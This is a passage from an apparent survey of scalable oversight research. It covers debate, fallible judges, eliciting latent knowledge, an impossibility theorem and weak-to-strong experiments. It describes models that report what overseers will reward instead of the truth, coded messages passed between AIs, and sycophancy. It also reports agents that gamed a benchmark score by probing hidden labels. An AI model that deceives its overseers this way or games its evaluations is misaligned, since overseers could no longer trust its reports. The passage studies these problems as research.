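The main theorem bounds Alice's payoff from both sides. An honest prover can secure an expected payoff of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on almost all questions, where $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. Against any strategy of Alice's, there is an estimator that holds her average payoff to

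$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. His work is modest compared with hers only if the number of subclaims per round is small, because it grows exponentially with that number.

The honest prover's guarantee rests on two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and the argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The claim that most studies support the drug has $\rho = 4$, no matter how many studies there are. A proof in which all of 100 steps must hold has $\rho = 100$, since any one error can sink it. (An earlier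 version of the paper defined stability differently, which made the main theorem's proof wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.)

If the only correct argument that a prover can find is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as the safer error, because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. As a result, some facts stay inaccessible to the overseer although both debaters know them. The guarantee is also an average over many questions. It gives models an incentive to learn to answer correctly, but an overseer may not be able to tell from the debate whether one particular answer is right.

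### Judges who make mistakes

These results treat human judgements as correct by definition, but real overseers get tired, misread things and miss errors. Zhang and colleagues let a person question a single model and make mistakes while checking its replies. Let $q$ now be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and $c$ the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes. A false claim then survives one round with probability at most

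$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q),$$

and survives $n$ identical rounds with probability at most $\bar{q}^{\,n}$.

The running example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. The schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If the schedule breaks a single requirement, a correct check misses it 99 times in 100, so $q = 0.99$. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, $\bar{q} = 0.991$, and it takes more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. The organiser has time for 20 checks, after which the bound on this risk is still about 83%.

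More time wouldn't help this organiser, because a good schedule also has to pass every check. Even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed probability that the organiser performs every check correctly is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, after 20 rounds, and practically zero after 300. More review therefore helps only if each check is reliable enough.

Several small checks can be more reliable than one large check. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking a claimed matrix product with the same total effort. Redoing the whole multiplication is exact in principle, but under their assumptions about human error it carries a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product. Five quick randomised tests reduce the risk to 3.3%, although each test, done correctly, catches a wrong product only half the time. The error rates are assumed, not measured, and both methods meet the 5% target if the multiplication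 is somewhat easier.

In another set of tests, one language model questioned another without any prescribed checks. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong initial answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without revision, and 101 of 151 correct ones. On harder questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted 32% of wrong answers and only 25% of correct ones. Its acceptance helped the overseer identify correct answers on the first set but not on the second, though the procedure was the same. Newer models may do better, but the result illustrates how a verifier can question answers without being able to tell which are correct when the questions are too hard for it.

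In the first study in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They then discussed each question with a language model whose direct answers were right for three of the four. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants were more accurate when the model was wrong.

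The second study gave people much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Participants first saw GPT-4's answer and knew that its answers were usually but not always correct. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help them evaluate its answer. Those with the list averaged 73% correct, and those without it 74%. Since GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, both groups would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

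Doing research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any of the answer's claims, including claims that didn't settle the question. If "the overseer can confirm it" meant only that the overseer ends up convinced, a persuasive falsehood would count as accessible. The definition therefore has to require a low risk of accepting false claims, which these participants didn't achieve.

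Individual skill varied a lot. Recchia and colleagues also gave the questions to ten people who researched them without seeing an AI answer. This group also averaged 73%, but two members scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer did harm. Still, someone with a web browser and 20 minutes could find many answers that most people with the same resources could not.

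Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant outperformed both the assistant alone and unassisted people. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. This strategy involves little verification and stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

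Judges' mistakes can also multiply when a learner trains on their verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that on some problems a learner can limit its mistakes to $d$ with a perfect judge, but makes on the order of $dk$ if the judge is wrong $k$ times. When a learner trains on ordinary labels, $k$ wrong labels add roughly $k$ mistakes in the long run. They also show that an answer can be checkable without being learnable through adversarial debate, so even a perfect judge may not be enough.

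### Answers backed by a track record

Certificates and debates suit facts that someone can establish by explicit reasoning. Lechner and colleagues doubt that AI systems' main advantage will be in establishing such facts. They think it is more likely to come from having learned things about the world that people haven't. They suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that actually occur. Such a model may have no argument for a prediction, and a second model that disagrees may have none either. A debate between them could then only compare their past results.

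Under a strict verification standard, the predicted shape of a protein that nobody has examined is inaccessible until a laboratory determines it. This seems too strict, because biologists can measure how often past predictions were right and reasonably rely on the next one, much as people trust experienced doctors. But the biologists have verified only the predictor's reliability on past cases, which supports a new prediction only if the new case is similar in the ways that matter. If a SmartVault had reported the diamond's location correctly for a thousand nights on which nobody touched the camera, that record would give the owner little reason to believe the report on a night when somebody touched it.

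## What a model could be trained to report

Under a training standard, a fact is accessible if some feasible training run, using only labels that people can produce, yields a model that reports the fact correctly, even if nobody can confirm the report. Biologists rely on training to carry over in this way when they use a protein predictor on proteins that no laboratory has examined.

Let $P$ be the set of questions for which the overseer can produce correct answers. A training method $A$ takes a set $D$ of labelled questions from $P$ and produces a reporter $A(D)$, which maps questions to answers. The fact that question $q$ has the answer $y$ is accessible if

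$$A(D)(q) = y \quad \text{for some feasible } A \text{ and some affordable } D \subseteq P.$$

The set $P$ grows with the overseer's skill, budget and tools. The method $A$ covers everything else about the run, including the model it starts from. The reporter is mainly useful when $q$ lies outside $P$, since an overseer who could label $q$ would hardly need it. Its answers in those cases depend on how it generalises from the labelled questions it was trained on.

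Read literally, the condition is too easy to meet. If the diamond is safe, training a reporter that always answers "yes" is enough to make its safety accessible. So the overseer has to choose $A$ and $D$ without knowing the answer, and the reporter has to be right across a whole class of questions, including some whose answer is "no". Even with these requirements, perfectly correct labels don't determine which reporter the training will produce.

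### Answers chosen for their score

Christiano described the difficulty in 2020, using his model that predicts what Alice will say. Suppose the overseer wants to train it to describe her thoughts as well. The overseer writes a loss $L(x, y)$, a penalty for giving answer $y$ to question $x$. It is low for correct answers where the overseer can check them, and low for plausible and consistent answers elsewhere. The hope is to get $M^*$, the model that puts its representation of Alice's thoughts into words. But training could also produce a model that follows the rule

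$$\pi(x) = \arg\min_y L(x, y),$$

which means "give whichever answer has the lowest penalty". Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. In effect, it replaces the question "Is Alice happy?" with the question "Which answer about Alice's happiness will the trainer like best?"

The trainer's reactions are accessible under Christiano's definition because the trainer can observe them. The model's existing machinery can therefore predict them, and the instrumental policy needs only a short instruction to swap one question for the other. $M^*$ needs the whole "last mile", so the instrumental policy may well be simpler.

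A weak model would carry out the instrumental policy badly because it would predict poorly what the trainer likes. As the model learns more about the world and its own training, the instrumental policy comes to give the answer with the lowest penalty, so $M^*$ can at best tie with it. If the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainer, $M^*$ does worse. Christiano saw one possible advantage for $M^*$, which is that simply reporting the truth takes less computation than working out the truth and then working out what to say. He didn't know how to exploit this, since always choosing the model that uses the least computation would probably reduce performance too much.

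### Two reporters with the same loss

To make the problem more concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor in their SmartVault example reasons with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which arrows show which variables depend directly on which others. The predictor fills in what the camera has shown and what the vault will do, calculates how probable each value of the other variables is, and uses the result to forecast the video. The people who label the training data also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. No real model is this simple, but Christiano and colleagues think that a good training method should at least work in this case.

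The owner trains the reporter on the easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on these:

- **The honest reporter** translates from the predictor's variables to the human ones. The predictor might have a variable for each point in space that records what is there, while people think of the diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The honest reporter finds the points occupied by the diamond and picks the matching description.
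- **The human simulator** ignores most of what the predictor has worked out. It takes only the earlier footage, the planned actions and the predicted footage, and calculates what a person who saw these would conclude.

People reach the right conclusion in every easy case, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. The reporters disagree only when a stronger AI finds a plan that would fool a person. If the plan swaps the diamond for a picture, the honest reporter reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. More labels of the same kind don't distinguish the two, and a single mistaken label can favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the honest reporter doesn't.

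Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, would find, and they don't claim it would be the human simulator. Their research method is a game in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for any plausible case in which it fails. One such case is enough to reject the strategy, so their counterexamples show what might go wrong but not how often.

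### Better labels and cheaper answers

One proposal improves the labels by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9, while an observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90 and sees no sign of them. The operator labels the example correctly where the observer would have been wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer now does worse in training than the honest one.

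The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks for all hundred hacks. This reporter also matches the operator's labels, but it fails when the AI uses an attack that no human would think of, such as one based on an undiscovered fact about transistors. The operator can now produce more labels, but the reporter can still match them by predicting what people could work out.

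*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a similar idea to train an "honest persona" in a language model. If a reviewer who sees only the model's output could have written the training data, the model's easiest strategy is to simulate that reviewer. The researchers therefore have another model write the data. They show it two instructions, one biased and one not, and tell it which response came from each. An outside reviewer lacks this information, but the researchers have it only because they planted the bias, so this method can't label a fact that nobody planted.

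Another of ARC's proposals keeps the labels unchanged and penalises computation. The human simulator has to work through a person's reasoning for every question, whereas the honest reporter can reuse what the predictor has already calculated. If honest reporting takes less computation, the penalty should favour it.

Christiano and colleagues answer that translation could require more computation as predictors grow. In a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, almost any question about the diamond might require looking at a great many of them. The computation needed to simulate a person doesn't grow with the predictor, so long as the training questions are easy enough for people to reason through. For training to favor the honest reporter, the data would need questions that take a great deal of computation to answer by simulation but not by translation. Hard questions alone wouldn't be enough,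 because some, such as what an encrypted message contains, would defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than their others and leave open whether a clever enough dataset could overcome it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and received 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and a counterexample to each. A popular suggestion was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's hidden state, on the theory that honest answers are informative. But a reporter could also pass information to the second AI in code. If nobody can check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, the reporter's answers about it can carry any message. Leaving out irrelevant questions doesn't fully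 solve this, because the observations may not settle some relevant ones either, such as whether somebody has tampered with the camera.

### The impossibility theorem

These arguments proceed case by case, so somebody could always propose another remedy. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues proved a general result. They represent the training environment as a causal influence diagram, a graph with variables for the state of the world, the AI's decision and the reward. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the AI has that information when it decides.

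A variable is *observable* for an agent at a decision if an arrow runs directly from the variable to that decision, and *latent* otherwise. The training reward can depend only on the developers' own observables. If the developers of a weather-reporting AI receive measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind but not sunshine, they can't directly reward correct answers about sunshine.

An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is *truthful* if $Y$ really has the value $y$. It is *honest* if $y$ is the agent's best guess:

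$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y},$$

where $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the agent's own model of the world and $o$ is what it observes. A football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so overrules a correct call, is honest but not truthful.

Some training standards require correct reports, while others require the model's own estimate. Friedl and colleagues show that if an agent is capable enough and its observations settle the answer with certainty, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. This condition is demanding, since even a perfect referee doesn't meet it when relying on linesmen who are right only 99% of the time.

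Rewarding honesty is not enough to produce a reporter that stays honest when the rewards stop. Economists can design an auction in which each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but this works because the auctioneer hands over the item. The owner of a trained reporter wants it to answer questions honestly even though no reward depends on the answers.

The theorem concerns *robustly capable* agents, which choose an optimal policy however the probabilities in the environment change. Let $S$ be the set of conditions available for training. Suppose that an evaluator rewards the answer it judges most likely, and that it makes no mistakes in $S$ but makes some outside it. Then any training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on $S$ may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. An evaluation simulator generalizes the human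 simulator to any evaluator, human or not.

The proof compares two goals: giving the most likely true answer and giving the answer that the evaluator believes. Within $S$ the evaluator is always right, so both goals lead to the same answers. An agent that perfectly pursues the second goal under all conditions therefore also achieves the first within $S$, and an indifferent strategy provides no basis for rejecting it. Outside $S$, the agent is wrong wherever the evaluator is wrong. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set as sound or faulty. A model trained on these labels could learn either to recognise faulty programs or to predict what the engineer would say, and the two would give different answers only when a fault was too subtle for the engineer to notice.

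The result can be worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an agent can learn to predict these mistakes, *every* robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than reporting the truth. Random mistakes are less harmful, since the agent can't predict them and may still do best by being honest. An overseer who occasionally makes random mistakes may therefore provide better labels than one who is consistently wrong about a particular kind of case.

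### What escapes the theorem

Friedl and colleagues summarise their result as saying that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This is somewhat broader than their theorem, which also assumes indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. This assumption almost immediately implies that the developers can't be certain of getting the honest agent. The theorem's main contribution is to show that an evaluation simulator always exists among the agents that do perfectly in training.

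Actual training methods aren't indifferent in the ordinary sense, since gradient descent finds some networks far more readily than others. If researchers established that it reliably finds honest reporters for some kind of question, the theorem wouldn't apply to those questions, even if the feedback still depended only on behaviour. The penalty on computation is a deliberate attempt to create such a preference. The theorem also wouldn't apply to feedback based on the model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest for future work. Nor would it apply if the evaluator made no mistakes anywhere, or if the overseer never used the agent outside the training conditions. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce an honest agent, so honest agents might be a rare result or the usual one.

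Friedl and colleagues mention that an AI could be better than a person at drawing conclusions from the same model of the world, but they assume that every agent makes optimal use of its model. Their theorem therefore does not cover an overseer who has all the evidence but lacks the time to work through it. Nor does it cover how much computation honesty takes compared with simulation, which is where ARC's penalty on computation was supposed to help. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If the agent had no variable corresponding to "the diamond", its developers would first have to work out what an honest answer would be.

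### Learning from a judge's verdicts

Debate could expand the set of producible labels, since a judge's verdict can replace an answer that nobody could have given unaided. In November 2026, Lechner and colleagues asked whether debaters can learn from such verdicts. They treat debate as online learning, in which a learner answers questions one at a time and tries to make few mistakes in total. In each round, a Proposer answers a new yes-or-no question, the Proposer and a Responder exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters never see the true answer. They know a set of rules that the judge might be following, but not which one the judge actually follows. Every question is checkable, meaning that a Proposer with the right answer always has arguments that win against any reply.

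Even so, the debaters may be unable to learn from past verdicts which arguments win. Lechner and colleagues define the debate learning dimension of a set of possible judges as the smallest number of mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee not to exceed without using randomness. For some sets this number is infinite, even though a winning argument exists for every question.

Opposed debaters can fail at something much simpler. Suppose the same question comes up in every round, and the Proposer has two possible opening arguments. One leads to the right verdict whatever the Responder says, while the other leaves the verdict up to the Responder's reply. Neither debater knows the answer or which argument is which, and the Responder always replies with the Proposer's own answer. If the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, which has a one-in-four chance, it wins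 every round, so it never changes its approach and always gives the wrong answer.

The usual objective for a Responder, to lose as few debates as possible in the worst case, doesn't rule this out. In the worst case the Proposer always has the decisive argument, so every Responder loses every debate and all count as equally good. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose counting only the defeats that the Responder could have avoided. In this example, their objective limits the expected number of mistakes to 1.5, however many rounds there are.

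Their objective also has a gap. In another example, the debaters know that almost every question has the answer "no", but the argument that proves it varies unpredictably. They don't know the answer to one special question, and the judge announces that answer no matter what they argue. Cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, because they remember the special answer after hearing it once. Opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds. No Proposer can count on winning more than half of the ordinary debates, so one that keeps getting the special question wrong half the time still has the best possible worst-case score. A Proposer that remembered the answer would satisfy the same objective, so the example shows only that the objective doesn't guarantee learning, not that opposed debaters can't learn.

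If the debate learning dimension is $d$, $k$ wrong verdicts can force on the order of $dk$ mistakes, though cooperating debaters with a suitable randomised strategy make at most $16dk$ on average. An example from Lechner and colleagues shows why verdicts are so fragile. The answer to every question is the same, but on each question one of the four possible exchanges of arguments misleads the judge. Debaters who can't tell which one it is get a correct verdict three times in four, and with a reliable judge they can keep their mistakes below nine on average. Now suppose that a third of the verdicts come out wrong whatever the debaters argue. The proportion of correct verdicts drops to

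$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

and the verdicts become as uninformative as coin tosses. Over $3k$ questions with about $k$ such failures, the debaters average $\tfrac{3}{2}k$ mistakes.

A fact can meet the verification standard but fail the training standard, because training may not find a convincing proof even when one exists. The protein predictor is the opposite case, since it learned to give correct answers without learning to prove any of them.

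### What a larger label budget buys

The training standard also depends on how many labels the overseer can pay for. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured this effect on yes-or-no language tasks. They priced a correct label at one unit and an unreliable label, written by a small model, at a tenth of a unit. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on unreliable labels and then on correct ones, and looked for the best mixture at each budget. The results are averages over three tasks on which guessing would score 50%.

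| Budget in units | Best accuracy | Share of unreliable labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | all |
| 65 | 70% | all |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | none |

An overseer who requires 80% accuracy would count these answers as accessible with a budget of 1,025 units but not with 257. Changing the training method to put two worked examples before each question also raised accuracy at 65 units from 70% to 75%, even though the examples had unreliable labels. At small budgets, buying only unreliable labels worked best, partly because strong models correct some of the errors in the labels they learn from.

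Larger models may need fewer labels. On a set of exam questions, even 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, while 256 brought out most of what the 70B version knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten. Ten labels are too few to teach the contents of an exam, so they must mostly have shown the model what the task was. With thousands of labels, it is harder to tell whether the model already had the information or learned it from the labels. The training standard counts the answers as accessible either way, which is a drawback when the goal is to find out what the model knew beforehand.

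Mallen and Belrose could set a price for a correct label because somebody already knew the answers. If nobody can follow a SmartVault plan, there may be no way to buy a correct label for it. A bigger budget would buy more labels for easy plans, and perhaps for somewhat harder ones, but the honest reporter and the human simulator agree on every plan that people can label correctly, so the extra labels would not distinguish between them.

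### Possible, likely or guaranteed

"Could be trained" can mean that at least one, most, or all training runs would succeed. A small experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* shows the difference. The researchers trained a model to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly, using a flawed reward that also gave credit for agreeing with wrong sums. Each training example described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. The researchers then tested the model with a description it had never seen in training, of an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all.

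Nine training runs differed only in their random seed. In six, the model learned to follow the description, and in the other three it kept agreeing with users who were wrong. On average, the models approved 22% of the wrong sums, compared with 48% for models trained without descriptions. Training a model to report which sums were wrong was therefore possible and fairly likely to work, but far from guaranteed.

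With one-digit sums, anyone can see which six runs succeeded. A SmartVault owner who trained nine reporters couldn't sort them this way, because the plans that matter have no labels. A majority vote would make sense only if the owner had reason to think that most runs succeed on plans like these, and success on easy plans is not a reason to think so.

How strictly to interpret "could" depends on how the overseer will use the answers. Someone who asks a reporter occasional questions and can tolerate a few mistakes may be content with "likely". The SmartVault needs a stricter standard, because if the reporter is wrong about even a few dangerous plans, the search for the best-looking plan may select those plans. Christiano and colleagues therefore want a method that works however training shapes the model's internals. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that such a method is possible at perhaps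 50%.

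## Experiments on whether trained reports go beyond their labels

For some questions, researchers can measure how often training produces a reporter that is right where its supervisor is wrong; the impossibility theorem doesn't establish this rate. They withhold the correct answers during training, then score the model's reports against them.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small language model in the overseer's place. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on correct answers to a task, then had it label new questions, on which it made mistakes. A much larger model, the student, learned from those labels alone. Another copy of the larger model learned from correct answers, and its accuracy $a_{\text{ceiling}}$ served as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance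 from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{student}} - a_{\text{supervisor}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{supervisor}}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A student that copies all of its supervisor's answers, as a perfect human simulator would copy a person's, has a PGR of 0.

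The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but by very different margins. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to 0 with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the gap between supervisor and student was small. On predicting which ChatGPT responses people would prefer, the PGR was usually about 0.1.

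Burns and colleagues improved some of these results without changing the labels. They added a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those predictions contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language questions from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Whether a fact is accessible under the training standard can therefore depend on a single term in the objective. But no method helped on every task. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels produced by the one before, worked well for chess but made little or no difference on the other tasks.

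The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the gap between the two models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, which seems encouraging. But Burns and colleagues caution that their students had never learned to predict what small models get wrong, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think. A human simulator may therefore be easier to learn than a simulator of a small model.

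Later work has mostly kept this design. In *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024), the PGR fell steadily as the gap between supervisor and student widened. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), Yao, Yang and colleagues proved bounds on the student's error and traced the main limits to the supervisor's errors and the training objective. They also concluded that training too hard on weak labels can make the student worse, as happened on the preference task.

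In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was again to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, and their best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks that they hadn't used to develop it. Low scores with earlier methods are therefore weak evidence that the student lacks the information.

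The 0.97 is probably too high, though. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR, so the hidden answers helped them choose their methods. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best. Some recovered correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers also tried another of the agents' methods, which had reached 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a point, which is within the noise.

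### Easy questions, then hard ones

A weak supervisor's labels are partly wrong, but the training standard assumes correct labels. An overseer may be able to supply those only for easier questions. Easy-to-hard experiments test this case by training on easy questions with correct labels and testing on harder ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a probe on a much harder task than the one it was trained on. They trained it on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 with labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They measured how often a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, which is 50% for guessing. The probe scored 87% with the 70-billion-weight version of the model but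 only 67% with the 8-billion-weight version. A method trained on unlabelled commands, half of them malicious, reached 75% with the smaller model, so that model held more information than the probe extracted. The same labels made much more information accessible in the larger model.

Political statements were harder. Canavan and colleagues asked the model whether comments that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy were accurate. Nearly all the methods they tried, including the number-trained probe, followed the comments' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. In another test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, while a character in the prompt agreed with one of them at random. The character's agreement lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, whereas putting one solution in the past or future tense changed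 it by less than two points for most methods.

These failures resemble the ambiguity between an honest reporter and a human simulator. Labels on statements about numbers don't determine whether the probe should follow truth, somebody's agreement, or political leaning on other kinds of questions. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods tend to follow whichever feature is most prominent in how the model processes the text. An overseer who doesn't know which feature that is can't predict how a probe trained on those labels will behave on other questions.

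Doing well on harder questions doesn't prove that a report is honest either. In the coding task of *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the training problems were easy or medium, and some of the test problems were very hard. The agents found that they could group the proposed solutions by the model that wrote them, and that some groups were right more often than others. Shortcuts of this kind also worked on the harder problems, so a method can score well without drawing on what the student knows about whether the code is correct.

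### Elicitation without outside labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with outside labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization, has a pretrained model label the questions itself. It searches for a set of labels $D$ with a high score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big) - I(D).$$

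The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label $y_i$ from its question $x_i$ and all the other labelled questions. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the sum and this count. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could score well by giving every question the same label. The search starts from about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score. The model then learns from the finished labels, through fine-tuning or from worked examples in its prompt.

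The results came close to those from correct labels, using Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics task and the 70B version for the others.

| Task | Accuracy with outside labels | Accuracy with the model's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 78.1% (correct labels) | 77.0% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0% (correct labels) | 90.9% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% (correct labels) | 79.7% |
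| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% (one person's label per example) | 68.0% |

The blog task matters most for the training standard. Five people who tried it were right about 60% of the time, and prompting the model with their labels gave worse results than having it label the posts itself. The method therefore elicited information that these people could neither supply nor check. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, it scored about as well as an assistant trained on human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

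They also built a task on which the method was bound to fail. The overseer was assumed to like poems about the sun, so the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned it. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and it did no better than guessing. It could surely have found the word "sun" if asked, but without outside labels it had no indication that this was the criterion.

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues showed in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods achieve most of this. Putting a couple of examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between giving no examples and giving many correct ones. Random labels carry no information about the answers, so this part of the gain must come from showing the model the form of the task. Using the model's own predictions as the next round's examples,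 and removing contradictions between them, closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

They also found a leak in the misconceptions task, where the check for contradictions used the correct labels. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government, the check required London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg to receive the same label because all four are wrong according to the answer key. A model that could identify only London as a capital would then label the other three correctly too. The leak doesn't affect the blog task, but when Shrivastava and colleagues ran the original code there and on the task of choosing the better response, label accuracy rose and then fell, and an overseer without correct answers wouldn't have known when to stop. Accuracy peaked at about 65% on the blog task before falling to 60%, and at about 75% on the response task before falling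 to 46%.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account in which coherence methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generates the data. If most people share a false belief and write about it consistently, the false answers may be easier to predict from one another than the true ones. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that these methods would bring out superhuman knowledge. A model could learn to repeat what people believe even without human labels.

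### Describing a better evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) describes an experiment with one-digit sums in which a model learned from flawed feedback paired with a description of the evaluator. A number $s$ represents how easily the evaluator is swayed. When the user's sum is wrong, the model scores 1 for saying so and $s$ for agreeing. The researchers drew $s$ from between 0.5 and 1.5 during training, then tested the model with the description for $s = 0$.

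Since $s$ averages 1, a model without access to its value gains nothing on average by pointing out a wrong sum. This helps explain why training without descriptions left the models as agreeable as before. Training with shuffled descriptions, which no longer matched the rewards, didn't help either.

The step beyond the training range was fairly small. Telling the truth earned more reward than agreeing whenever $s$ was below 1, as it was in half the training range, so the model had to continue a pattern it had seen rather than discover that a strict evaluator would want the truth. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep from each run by testing at $s = 0.25$, so the held-out conditions influenced the choice. They could compute the reward only because they knew which sums were right.

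Another experiment in the paper gave the model no examples of the behaviour it was meant to produce. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses written from four political perspectives, two progressive and two conservative, each with a description of the perspective. They then asked for responses that would satisfy an unbiased evaluator. An AI grader judged 65% of the paired responses even-handed, compared with 50% after training without descriptions. But the model had scored 82% before any of this training. The descriptions limited the damage from biased data, but they didn't bring out anything the original model wasn't already expressing.

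### Drawing out knowledge or teaching it

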